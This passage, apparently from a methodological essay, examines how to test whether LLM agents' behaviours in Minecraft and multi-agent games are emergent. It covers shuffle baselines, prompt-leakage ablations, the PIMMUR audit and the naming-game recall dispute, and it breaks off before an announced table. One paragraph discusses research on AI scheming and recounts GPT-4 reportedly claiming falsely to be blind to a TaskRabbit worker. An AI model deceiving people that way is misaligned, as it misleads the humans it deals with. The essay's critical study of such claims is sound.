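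Runs are independent only if each starts with a fresh world, empty memories and no library of skills shared with other runs. Ideally, they should also use different maps. If agents ration food in fifty runs on a map where food is scarce, they might still rarely do so on other maps.

Simpler games make it easier to study many groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested strategies that language models wrote for games in which players can help the group or look after themselves. For each game, a model wrote 512 selfish and 512 cooperative strategies. The researchers then drew players at random from these sets, 200 times for every mixture of selfish and cooperative players, so the group results did not depend on a few unusual players. However, the largest groups had 256 members, so two all-selfish groups of that size would share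 about half their strategies, which makes the 200 draws less independent than they appear.

### Random actions and shuffled records

Researchers can estimate how often accidents look purposeful by replacing the model with a program that picks actions at random. They can then apply the four conditions for scaffolding to the program's logs and count the blocks that qualify. Willis and colleagues use a similar random comparison to judge how varied their strategies are. On their scale, a score of 1 means that a set of strategies is as varied as one made of random numbers.

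A random builder is a weak baseline because it would hardly build anything. A program that follows a blueprint but sometimes gets the coordinates wrong would be a fairer comparison. If its misplaced blocks rarely met the conditions for scaffolding while the agent's often did, placement errors would be a poor explanation for the agent's scaffolding.

For behaviour that involves several agents, researchers can shuffle the records of real runs. *Understanding confounding effects in linguistic coordination* (2014) applies this method to human conversation. People who talk to each other tend to write or say similar amounts, but this may be because the subject calls for long or short replies. The researchers shuffled the replies within each conversation, which kept the subject the same but broke the link between each remark and its reply. The similarity dropped significantly, so people were also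 responding to the length of the previous remark.

The same method could test whether the dragon hunters responded to one another's deaths. A researcher would shift one agent's log by an hour relative to the others and count how often that agent still arrived near a dead teammate's belongings within five minutes of the death. If it did so as often as in the unshifted logs, the apparent rescues would mostly result from the agents working close together.

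### A test for coordination among agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used shuffled records to test language-model agents in a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate or see one another's guesses. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total keeps swinging past the target, so they need to take on different roles.

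Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. One contained only instructions for the game. Another also gave each agent a personality, and the last added a request to think about what the others might do. One measure of coordination was

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),

where V_t is the group's error in round t and X_{k,t} is how far agent k's guess was from an equal share of the target. I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's error helps to predict the next error better than the agents' separate contributions can explain.

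Short records can produce a positive S by chance, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. In some versions, he swapped guesses among the agents within a round, which removed any stable roles. In others, he shifted the agents' guesses in time, which kept each agent's pattern but disrupted the timing between agents.

About 3.5% of groups passed this test individually at the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 5% expected if no group coordinated. But for all 600 groups combined, the p-value (the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no coordination) was below 10⁻¹⁶. On this measure, there is evidence of coordination only in the pooled data. A researcher with one group would probably have found nothing, and couldn't have trusted a positive result. Another measure, based on pairs of agents, was more sensitive, and 32% of groups passed it individually.

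Riedl also compared the agents with a stricter baseline, a simple program that always guesses the middle of the remaining range. Groups of these programs follow the feedback without coordinating, and can usually win only if the target is divisible by the number of players. In one version of the pair analysis, only the agents told to think about others showed more coordination than this program would produce (p = 0.025). When Riedl instead corrected the same data for a steady trend over time, those agents failed the test and the agents in the other two conditions passed.

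Riedl considers the comparison with the simple program more informative, which seems reasonable. Still, a p-value of 0.025 is not very strong evidence when so many tests were run, and a result that reverses with the choice of baseline needs confirmation. Stronger evidence comes from a measure of how well groups of three agents predict the team's next error. Only the agents told to think about others scored clearly above zero, but success rates were similar under all three prompts. The most stable coordination appeared only when the prompt encouraged it, so it would not count as unprompted.

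### Agents told to do what they want

Repeated runs can also reveal a model's habits. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no task and told them they could do what they wanted. The agents were not in a game, but they had a memory and could send messages to a human operator. Szeider ran each of six models three times. Each run had ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the agent wrote a note to itself for the next.

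Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One o3 agent designed an algorithm based on ants that leave warning signals for one another, wrote code for it and checked the code for bugs. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One Gemini agent wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle. In the remaining seven runs, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

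| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One run per model would not have shown that GPT-5 was consistent and Grok varied. A shuffle test suggests that the consistency is real. When the eighteen labels are assigned to the runs at random, three or more models each have the same label across all their own runs in only about 1.2% of arrangements. Randomness in word choice doesn't explain the differences between models either. Szeider set the temperature to zero for both GPT-5 and Grok, yet only Grok's runs varied.

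Szeider describes some of the models as deterministic, but three runs per model are too few to show that. A behaviour that appears in all three could have a true rate as low as 37%. No agent asked for more capabilities in any of the eighteen runs, so by the rule for behaviour that never appears, the overall rate is below about 17%. The rate for any one model, with only three runs, could still be 60%.

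The classification is less certain than it looks in the table. Szeider does not describe a coding procedure or mention independent coders, and appears to have defined the patterns after seeing the runs. Grok's project, a system for simulating emotions, had "philosophical undertones", so another coder might have labelled it differently. The operator's replies may also have influenced some agents. Claude Opus agents sent an average of 7.7 messages per run, and one changed its thinking after the operator mentioned being mortal. The o3 agents averaged only 0.7, so the operator probably had little influence on their preference for projects.

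### The dispute over anecdotes

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Their argument applies equally to harmless behaviour in games. The most famous anecdote from the ape research concerns Washoe, a chimpanzee who knew 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan.

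When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" at the sight of a swan, she may have invented a name for it, or she may have signed both words because she could see both things. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how many other pairs of signs she made and how many of them made no sense, but her trainers mostly recorded the impressive cases.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace initially hoped to show that apes could learn language. He recorded every session with his chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim to give suitable answers. Nim's longest "sentence", of sixteen signs, was a repetitive request for an orange. Terrace concluded that the chimpanzees might simply have been signing until they got what they wanted, and funding for the field collapsed after he published.

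Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on AI. They discuss a well-known story in which GPT-4 reportedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. However, a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model, and the full transcript is not public. Summerfield and colleagues accept that examples are useful illustrations, but want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurred and compare it with a control condition.

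Defenders of anecdotes reply that a single verified case proves that a behaviour is possible. If the behaviour is so sophisticated that only a capable agent could produce it, one example demonstrates the capability. Safety researchers may also have good reason to report a dangerous behaviour before they know how common it is.

Summerfield and colleagues answer with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. One call is not enough to tell whether the player cheated or made a mistake. This is a good objection when the behaviour could easily be an accident, but an agent is very unlikely to accidentally record the flight of two Eyes of Ender and calculate where their paths cross. That happened only once, which is enough to show that a Gemini 4 Argon agent can do it with that harness, but not how often it would.

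The dirt pillars in the dragon run are nearly as convincing, because auratian's messages link them to a need. APT's scaffolding is supported by only one picture and no count, so it is closer to the "water bird" case.

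## Whether the instructions or the software suggested the behaviour

A game-playing agent gets most of its cues in writing, so they are easier to find than the gestures of the chimpanzee Nim's trainers. Researchers can also delete a cue and run the agent again. But cues range from direct orders to single words in function names, and some behaviour comes from software that runs without calling the model.

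### Degrees of prompt leakage

The table lists the main forms of prompt leakage, starting with the most explicit.

| Form | Minecraft example | What the model may still have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | The dragon hunters' standing orders to build tools when manual work was slow or unreliable | Which tools to build |
| Worked example | MINDcraft's sample dialogues, in which agents share materials | Seeing that the example fits the case |
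| Hint | APT's request to consider how building one part could obstruct access to another | A solution to the problem that the hint raises |
| Role description | "Construction engineer", in the building benchmark by Lee and colleagues | The choice of one professional habit over another |
| Tool or library default | A MINDcraft mode that places torches | Possibly nothing |
| Stored memory | An old plan that APT's harness adds to the prompt | The original idea, if the agent had it without help |
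| Revealing setting | Civ50's goal of a thriving civilisation | The particular offices and rules |

Less explicit cues are not necessarily weaker. A library default may appear nowhere in the prompt and still produce the same behaviour in every run. A direct instruction can leave much of the behaviour unspecified. The dragon-hunting agents were told to build tools, but the published instructions do not describe the counter the agents made to stop leftover code from programs that had run out of time. According to Faldor and colleagues, 1,519 of the programs referred to this counter.

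Worked examples are easy to miss when the harness selects them during play. White and colleagues explain that MINDcraft compares the current conversation with a store of examples and adds the most similar ones to the prompt. If a stored example showed an agent stacking dirt to finish a wall, the harness would probably add it just as the agents began to discuss a wall they couldn't reach. To someone who had read only the fixed part of the prompt, the agent would then seem to have thought of stacking dirt by itself.

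An agent's default settings can look like the model's personality. The setup guide for Lemonade Server, a program for running language models on one's own computer, includes a sample MINDcraft profile that switches on nine of ten modes, including "hunting", "item_collecting", "torch_placing", "elbow_room" and "idle_staring". If the modes do what their names suggest, a viewer might see a cautious character that lights its camp, keeps its distance and looks at passers-by. None of that would be evidence about the profile's model, a small one with seven billion parameters.

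Whether a cue is a flaw depends on the claim being made. The construction engineer role is harmless in a benchmark that measures how well models build, and would be a problem only if someone cited scaffolding from that benchmark as unprompted behaviour.

### Pillars built by the pathfinding plugin

The library default that matters most for scaffolding is in *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, the route-planning plugin that can build pillars. According to its documentation, a program gives the plugin a destination, and the plugin scores each movement and looks for the route with the lowest total. Placing or breaking a block adds one point by default, so a short pillar can score lower than a long detour. The plugin's default movement settings allow pillars, and they apply unless the program supplies its own.

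One of the plugin's standard goals moves the character to a position from which it can place a given block. If a harness used that goal for every block in a blueprint, the character might build a pillar beside each high wall, even though the blueprint had no pillars.

Two other defaults could produce behaviour that looks clever. The plugin cannot use ladders, according to its documentation, so a character sent to the upper floor of a house might build a pillar next to a ladder. It also won't plan a drop of more than four blocks onto solid ground, so a character on top of an eight-block pillar may have to dig away the blocks under its feet until it is low enough to step off. This would look like tidying up, although the bottom of the pillar would probably remain.

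When an agent appears to invent a pillar, at least three things may have happened. The model may have written a program that places each block under the character. It may have requested only a route to a high place, and the plugin added the pillar. Or it may have requested the route because it predicted that the plugin would build a pillar. The program's code would distinguish the first case from the other two, and the agent's messages might show which of those two occurred.

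A standard plugin may have built the best-documented pillars, the ones that the dragon hunters used to reach the healing crystals. Faldor and colleagues correctly write that the agents had no human-written tools on top of the standard library, but the plugin they loaded includes a routine for climbing on placed blocks. They recorded every program, so they could check whether the agents placed the dirt themselves or the routine did.

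The agents may also have read about the technique. Their instructions included the location of Mineflayer's documentation. The plugin's own documentation includes sample code with the comment "Do not build 1x1 towers when going up", followed by a line that adds a material to the "allowed scaffolding items". Even if no agent opened that page, the developers supplied the plugin as one of the agents' tools. By a strict definition, climbing on placed blocks was therefore not an unprompted technique in this run, although the diagnosis in auratian's messages came from the model.

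Researchers could find out how much the plugin contributes with a harness ablation that switches off one-block towers. They would also have to empty the plugin's list of scaffolding materials, because it can place blocks for other movements, such as crossing a gap. If pillars still appeared, the agents' own programs must have built them. If not, the plugin had been doing the building, though an agent might have been counting on it. The plugin also has a function that reports whether it is currently placing blocks. If the harness recorded this whenever a new block appeared, researchers could tell which pillars the plugin built without a second set of runs.

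### The PIMMUR audit

Several of the agent societies described earlier had prompts that encouraged the reported behaviour. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines how common this is by auditing simulations in which groups of language-model agents stand in for people. Its September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers. The auditors searched four databases for papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. They registered their plan in advance but later changed the search terms and one of the databases. Language models did most of the screening, and their decisions on a sample of 100 records closely matched those of two people.

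The name combines the initials of six principles. The table gives the share of studies that met each one, leaving out studies with too little information to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | All studies | Open-ended agent societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, role or similar traits | 85.4% | 100% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another's messages or actions, not to figures that the researcher has made up | 92.6% | 100% |
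| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% | 100% |
| Minimal-Control | The instructions do not steer agents towards the reported result | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot work out from the instructions what the study is about | 37.7% | 87.5% |
| Realism | The researchers compare the results with data about real people | 36.1% | 0% |

91.1% of the studies failed at least one principle, and only 14 clearly met all six. The auditors think the true compliance rates are lower, because researchers who don't publish their prompts probably follow the principles less often.

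To check Minimal-Control, six language models read each study's prompts and stated goal, and judged whether the prompts steered agents towards that goal. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of the prompts. The auditors say these prompts imposed constraints that determined the outcome in advance, but their method doesn't support a claim that strong, because the models judged only whether the wording could steer an agent. The models also disagreed widely, with GPT-5.6 Terra flagging 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27%. On a sample of 33 simulations, agreement with human judgment (kappa) ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, partly because the models tended to flag assigned personality traits, which the human judges accepted as a way of making agents differ. The finding that steering is common is believable, but the 50.6% figure is uncertain.

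For Unawareness, the auditors gave six models the original instructions and asked them to name the phenomenon under study. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. This measures what a model can recognise when asked, and the question itself revealed that there was a study by referring to the phenomenon "the user is studying on you". An agent busy with its task might never think about the study. In a pilot with 39 papers and older models, the rate was 50.8%, and the auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, although the two sets of papers were different.

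The audit includes only ten studies of open-ended agent societies, the category closest to Civ50. Judging by the percentages, the auditors could assess the prompts of only eight. Three of the eight avoided steering, and in seven, most of the models failed to recognise the study's aim. This makes sense, because a village in a sandbox game looks less like a famous experiment than the prisoner's dilemma does. These results suggest that steering instructions are a greater worry than recognition in such games. But with so few studies, the true share that avoid steering could be anywhere between about 9% and 76%.

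### Five experiments repeated

The auditors also repeated five published experiments and changed the features that broke their principles. Four of the five effects became weaker.

In the clearest case, thirty agents discussed a fake news story that two of them believed at the start. The original prompt included a statement that people often show confirmation bias and an instruction that agents "should demonstrate a similar tendency". With that instruction, an average of 56.1% of agents believed the story at the end, compared with 32.8% without it. The auditors then reworded the rest of the prompt to check whether the difference was just a reaction to any change of wording. A gap of 16 percentage points remained, down from 23. In their stated reasoning, agents with the original prompt repeated the instruction about bias, while agents without it often called for independent verification.

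In an experiment on friendship, three agents each had to decide whether they liked the other two. Balance theory, from social psychology, holds that people tend to settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". The original prompt listed who liked whom and asked for a new opinion, and 60.7% of runs ended in a balanced pattern. When agents instead had to learn about one another by talking, the share fell to 34.4%. Changing one feature at a time showed that more interaction alone made little difference, varied personalities reduced the balanced share by 14 points, and hiding the theory reduced it by 26 points. Some agents given the original prompt had named the theory in their reasoning. However, the new version also replaced a choice between "positive" and "negative" with free text that a program scored for sentiment, so some of the drop may come from the change in measurement.

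The third experiment was a telephone game, in which fifteen agents passed a message along a chain. The original prompt included a request for accuracy. When the auditors removed this request, the messages drifted faster from the starting message.

In the herd-effect experiment, a model answered a multiple-choice question and then learned how many others had chosen a different answer. The auditors replaced the tally with a conversation, and the model switched to the group's answer less often. This is weaker evidence of leakage than the fake news result, because a few turns of conversation may be less persuasive than a statement that ten others chose B.

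The fifth effect persisted when the auditors changed the setup. In the original experiment, new agents joined a network one at a time and chose friends, and a few agents ended up with far more friends than the rest. The prompt had stated how many friends each agent already had. The auditors withheld those numbers and let the newcomers talk to everyone, but friends were still distributed in a similarly uneven way. A flawed prompt is therefore a reason to repeat an experiment, since the result may still be true.

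These five experiments cannot show how many of the 576 studies would hold up. The auditors chose them partly because each had a suspect design, and ran them on models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. But the fake news result shows that a sentence or two can produce much of an effect that looks social.

The audit is also limited to simulations that researchers offer as evidence about human society, though its language about "emergent" behaviour might suggest a wider scope. The auditors exclude studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves. An agent building in Minecraft doesn't need a life story, and nobody has to compare its tower with human data, so failing Profile or Realism would not be a fault. Minimal-Control and Unawareness are still relevant, since they concern whether the behaviour came from the agent or from the experimenter. But the auditors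 assessed these two by reading prompts, which would not reveal that the pathfinding plugin had built a pillar.

### An ablation for scaffolding

The auditors counted an instruction as steering if the simulation could run without it but the reported behaviour would plausibly disappear. They acknowledge that the most accurate test would be to delete the instruction and rerun the simulation, which they could not do for hundreds of studies. That test is quite feasible for a single report such as APT's.

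APT's prompts contain at least three cues that might have suggested scaffolding: the hint about access, the expert role and the retrieved plans. Suppose researchers used each version of the prompts to request 50 blueprints of a tall tower and counted how many contained scaffolding. The counts below are invented, and each column shows one possible result.

| Prompt version | Cues don't matter | Hint matters | Plans matter | Any cue is enough |
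|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three cues | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| No access hint | 29 | 8 | 28 | 29 |
| No expert role | 31 | 29 | 30 | 28 |
| No retrieved plans | 28 | 27 | 7 | 30 |
| None of the three | 29 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

If the cues made no difference, the claim that the scaffolding was unprompted would be much stronger. It would still not be certain, because the word "tower", the rest of the prompt or the model's training could have suggested the scaffolding.

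If scaffolding became rare without the access hint, the model would deserve only partial credit, for solving a problem given in the prompt.

If scaffolding depended on the retrieved plans, the agents probably copied most of it, and the few cases that appeared without any plans would be the ones to study.

The last column shows why researchers need to remove the cues together as well as separately. Removing any one cue seems to change nothing, because the other two are enough to keep the behaviour going. Someone who tested only single deletions would wrongly conclude that the prompt had no influence. Adding each cue back to the bare prompt separately would confirm the pattern. Those three versions would complete the eight possible combinations of cues and bring the experiment to 400 blueprints. Researchers could count the scaffolding in the blueprint code without running the game.

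Small differences in such a table mean little. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of blueprints with scaffolding under two versions, and each version has n blueprints, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With shares near 60% and 50 blueprints per version, the margin is 19 percentage points, or about ten blueprints. A fall from 30 to 24 could therefore easily be due to chance. A result of 30 against 29 would also not rule out a moderate effect. With 200 blueprints per version, the margin would be about 10 points.

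Chen and Gao found that memory greatly improved the buildings, so if the retrieved plans were deleted, scaffolding might disappear only because the designs got worse. It would be better to keep the plans and remove only the scaffolding from them. Every trial should also use the same fixed set of plans, because otherwise one early blueprint could influence all the later ones.

Two more versions of the prompt would help interpret the result. One would replace the hint with an unrelated sentence of similar length, to check whether any change to the prompt has the same effect. The other would reverse the instructions, as the auditors did, and tell the model that every part of the building is easy to reach. If the model still added scaffolding, its choice would depend little on whether the builder needed any.

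### Shuffling the directory

The parallel test for Ada's leadership in Civ50 is to shuffle the agent directory for each new colony. Before the first run, the researchers would have to decide what counts as a leader, perhaps the agent that receives the most requests for approval.

Even ten colonies could be enough to show that list order affects which agent leads. If all fifty agents were equally likely to lead, the agent listed first would have about a 1.6% chance of leading two or more of the ten colonies.

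Even if the list is shuffled, agents looking for an obvious coordinator could pick Ada because that name comes first alphabetically among those in the files that Y Combinator published. Researchers could check this by calling the agent Willa instead. They should also be wary of names in general, because the original friendship-network experiment had to shuffle agents' names to correct for the model's preference for some of them.

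None of this would explain why the colony had a leader at all. To find out, the researchers would have to remove the directory and let agents learn one another's names by meeting. If one agent still approved everyone's requests, the colony did not need the directory to form a hierarchy. If small local groups formed instead, the directory had helped create the hierarchy as well as determine which agent led it.

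### The objection that no prompt is neutral

A sceptic could object that these tests look for unprompted behaviour, which does not exist because the wording of any prompt suggests something. A model whose prompt no longer gives it the expert role still has the default manner it learned in training. In the auditors' own telephone game, the cleaned-up prompt dropped the request for accuracy but still included the instruction to pass the message on "in your own words", which invites agents to change it.

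The objection is right that no version of a prompt can serve as a perfectly neutral baseline. But researchers don't need one to measure how much a behaviour depends on wording. They can write many versions of the same request and see how far the results vary. Some variation will be due to chance. If each version has n runs, p is the average rate of the behaviour and s² is the variance of the rates across versions, then the variance due to wording is roughly

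s² − p(1 − p)/n.

Suppose ten wordings of a request for a tower each produce 50 blueprints, and 60% of all the blueprints include scaffolding. Chance alone would give the ten rates a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 8 points, differences in wording account for a standard deviation of only about 4, and the behaviour is fairly stable across wordings. If it is 30 points, nearly all of the variation comes from wording, and a report based on one prompt is weak evidence of what the model usually does.

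The answer applies only to the versions of the request that the researchers thought of. If all ten versions mention access, the researchers cannot detect the effect of that hint by comparing them. It helps to have people who don't know the hypothesis write some of the versions.

Dependence on the prompt is not always a bad sign. If the builder stopped putting up scaffolding once the prompt said it could fly, that would be evidence for reasoning, because a builder that can fly doesn't need scaffolding. But deleting the word "expert" does not change the height of the wall or the builder's reach, so if the builder then stops putting up scaffolding, it probably wasn't doing so because the task required it.

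## Whether the model recalled the behaviour or worked it out

An agent whose prompt contains no hint of scaffolding may still have learned about it in training. Minecraft players have long stacked dirt to reach high places, and the game now has a block called scaffolding. According to the Minecraft Wiki, the game's makers announced the block on September 29, 2018 and added it to the Java Edition in version 1.14, released on April 23, 2019. Sportskeeda's player guide *Minecraft* describes the block as a building aid that is easy to place and destroy and can quickly be stacked into a tower.

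All the language models in the scaffolding reports are newer than the scaffolding block, so their training data very probably describes both the block and the older dirt pillar. A model may therefore have reproduced the strategy from its training text or code (which researchers call training-data recall) rather than invented it, even if the prompt didn't suggest it.

### Recall, application and invention

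An agent can rely on its training to different degrees. The table describes three, using the example of a builder that puts a dirt pillar beside a tower.

| Grade | What the agent does | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Reproduces a design or program from its training, pillar included, whether or not the pillar is useful | Near-copies of known code; pillars where everything is within reach |
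| Application | Knows that players climb on temporary blocks, notices that this wall is too high, and fits a pillar to it | Pillars that appear when the agent needs them and not otherwise |
| Invention | Works out from the properties of blocks that a stack of them would make a step, without having met the idea | The same pattern in a model whose training contained nothing similar |

Implicit reasoning covers application and invention, where the agent works out a step from what the situation requires, but not verbatim recall. For Chen and Gao's blueprints, only application is a realistic claim.

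*CreativityBench* (2026), a test of improvised tool use, defines creative tool use as working out what an object's physical properties allow and using the object in a novel and unconventional way. This standard is close to invention. Dirt blocks have the right properties for a step, but using them as one stopped being unconventional years ago. A model that does it today may be recalling the idea from its training text rather than inventing it, as the first player did.

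Invention is also very hard to prove. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, considers the idea that some of their abilities are emergent in the sense that the models did not learn them from data. Proving this would require showing that the training data contained nothing the ability could have been based on. Few developers publish their training data, and even when they do, a search for exact wording would miss a tutorial that described the technique in other words.

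Human players also use the dragon hunters' low shelters, dirt pillars and two-throw search, so these are best regarded as possible cases of application.

### The naming-game dispute

The most detailed published argument about recall concerns the naming game, in which players meet in random pairs and are rewarded for picking the same name. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 language-model agents play it, using ten letters of the alphabet as names. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt included the agent's last five rounds but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

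Whole groups nevertheless settled on one letter, by about the fifteenth round with three of the four models. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The researchers then found two less obvious effects, using only two letters at a time:

- **Collective bias.** Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M over Q 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. By the third round the figure was 56.3%, and groups tended to settle on M.
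- **Committed minorities.** The researchers added agents that always used the letter the group had rejected. With enough of them, the whole group switched. The share required ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may have reproduced what the research literature says about such games. They gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked them whether the setup resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Flint Ashery and colleagues responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). The table sets out the argument and the reply.

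| Premise of the objection | Evidence for it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The models recognise the setup | Most identified a coordination game | They took it for a game between two players, while most research on the naming game concerns large groups |
| They know that repeating a successful choice is a good move | Most recommended it | The payoffs in the prompt make this a natural inference anyway |
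| They know that such games end in agreement | Many predicted it, though they did less well on this question | They meant agreement between two players |
| So the groups agreed because the models reproduced known results | The outcome would look the same either way | Pairs that locked in their first success would get stuck on different letters |

The reply supports the point about pairs with a test in which each of its models was asked five times whether it was facing one player or a whole population, and every model answered "one player" all five times.

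The figures from the original experiment support the last reply too. In the two-letter game, agents repeated a letter after a match 99.4% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time. If they had always done so, a Q player and an M player who met would have swapped letters, and the number of players using each letter would never have changed. The groups could agree only because agents sometimes departed from this rule, for example by looking further back than the last round.

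But an agent can adapt to its partners and still be using something it learned in training. Texts about cooperation often include advice to watch what others do and go along with it. If each agent applied that advice flexibly, the group could reach agreement through interaction without any agent having a new idea. Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "emergent". Flint Ashery and colleagues use it for group-wide coordination that results from local interactions without central direction. Barrie and Törnberg ask whether the behaviour is new to the model.

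The results with committed minorities rule out a fixed script in which the agents settle on one letter regardless of what happens, but not a remembered rule such as "match your partner". An agent following that rule would also switch once enough partners kept choosing the other letter.

Collective bias is the hardest result to explain as recall of published work. Suppose an agent plays one letter while its partner plays the other. The agent then switches, but its new partner plays the letter it just gave up. Llama 3.1 agents in this position returned to their original letter 84.8% of the time if it was M, but only 45.1% if it was Q. Nothing in the theory of conventions favours M, and the bias differed between models, which is good evidence that the agents were not simply repeating published results. The bias is not evidence of reasoning either, since an agent has no reason to treat the two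 letters differently. It looks like a quirk of the model, a third possibility besides recall and reasoning.

Barrie and Törnberg also point to a rule in the simulation code that makes an agent discard its other names after a match. In their view, this makes it trivial that agents repeat a successful name. The reply defends the rule as standard in the game, and says the real puzzle is how pairs that have agreed on different names end up with the same one. The rule also can't have fully determined the choices in the two-letter game, because agents there occasionally dropped a letter that had just succeeded.

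Barrie and Törnberg show that the models know a lot about this kind of game, so agreement alone is weak evidence of anything spontaneous. They don't show that the agents used this knowledge while playing. Their questions, much like the recognition test in the PIMMUR audit, invited the models to look for a theory. The reply shows that knowing the game does not determine how a group will behave, but it concedes that contamination is a real problem elsewhere. In informal tests with the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, most models said they had based their choices on the literature.

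Recall is harder to rule out for a lone builder than for a group playing the naming game, because the builder has no partners and its behaviour can't have arisen from interaction with them. Any recent model could explain scaffolding if asked, but this would show only that the knowledge was available, not that the builder used it. The dragon hunters, for example, fought for hours before they acted on the well-known fact that the crystals heal the dragon. The builder's equivalent of collective bias would be a detail that no guide could have supplied, such as a pillar whose height and position suit an unusual building. Unlike the bias towards M, such a detail would also be useful, so it would be evidence of reasoning as well as evidence against copying.

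Van Duijn and colleagues raise the same doubt about the larger society in *Project Sid*. They warn of "a thin line between emergence and retrieval", because the agents' jobs and customs are all common in the text that models learn from.

### Tests that change the need

Experimenters can change a builder's need for temporary blocks and see whether its behaviour changes too. A model with a good memory would also pass several tests of this kind.

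| Change | Expected from a remembered habit | Expected from reasoning | How a good recaller could also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the builder fly | Scaffolding stays | Scaffolding disappears | Guides mention that creative-mode players can fly |
| Lower the building | Scaffolding stays if the request still mentions a tower | Scaffolding disappears once everything is within reach | Pictures and tutorials rarely show scaffolding around low houses |
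| Supply a ladder | Temporary blocks appear anyway | The agent uses the ladder if that is easier | Ladders are familiar too |
| Make unsupported blocks fall | The agent builds platforms that collapse | The agent builds solid columns from the ground up | Sand and gravel already fall in Minecraft |
| Rename the items | Scaffolding becomes rare | Scaffolding remains about as common | The model may see through the new names |
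| Change the builder's reach | Scaffolding starts at the usual height | Scaffolding starts at the new limit | The model may remember the general principle and apply it |

The agent needs to learn about each change, either from the prompt or by trying things out. If the prompt states the new rule, it should not mention access or climbing. Runs with an irrelevant new rule can serve as a control, as in a prompt ablation.

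Lowering the building is informative only if the experimenters also request low towers and tall houses, to separate the effects of height and wording. Most towers are tall, so a model that associates the word "tower" with scaffolding would otherwise appear to be responding to height. The counts below are invented and assume 50 blueprints per request.

| Request | If the agent follows the word | If the agent follows the need |
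|---|---|---|
| A tower 15 blocks high | 40 | 40 |
| A tower 5 blocks high | 40 | 3 |
| A house 15 blocks high | 3 | 40 |
| A house 5 blocks high | 3 | 3 |

Coders should record every way of reaching the top, including standing on the unfinished wall, and not only dirt pillars.

Changing the reach is a stricter test because the correct answer becomes a number that ordinary guides don't contain. An agent on the ground one block from a wall can build on a surface if

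z ≤ 1.6 + √(r² − 1),

where r is the reach and z the height of the surface. A reach of 2.5 blocks lowers the usual limit of about six blocks to about four, and a reach of 8 raises it to about nine and a half. If an agent began using temporary blocks at four blocks in one world and at nine or ten in the other, it would have to be taking the new rule into account. It could still have learned from a guide that players stack blocks when they can't reach. That would be application, which is all that a claim of implicit reasoning needs.

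The ladder test needs care because agents often ignore help. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents working on computer tasks whose solutions were available in the environment. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50% of cases. On AppWorld, they saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts and used it in fewer than 7%. Some may have thought the command was a cheat. Even so, an agent that walks past a ladder and stacks dirt may not have paid attention to the ladder, so its dirt pillar would be weak evidence of a memorised routine. The harness also needs to let the agent climb the ladder, since the common pathfinding plugin cannot.

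### Games with new names and new rules

Researchers have disguised familiar games to find out how much models depend on remembering them. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised tic-tac-toe. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a three-by-three grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so claiming a number is the same as marking a cell. A harder version adds 5 to every number and makes the winning total 30.

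Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. Rada and Lisý counted how often each model chose a best possible move, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. They also checked how often the name "tic-tac-toe" appeared in summaries of the model's reasoning. The table compares the ordinary game with the harder disguise.

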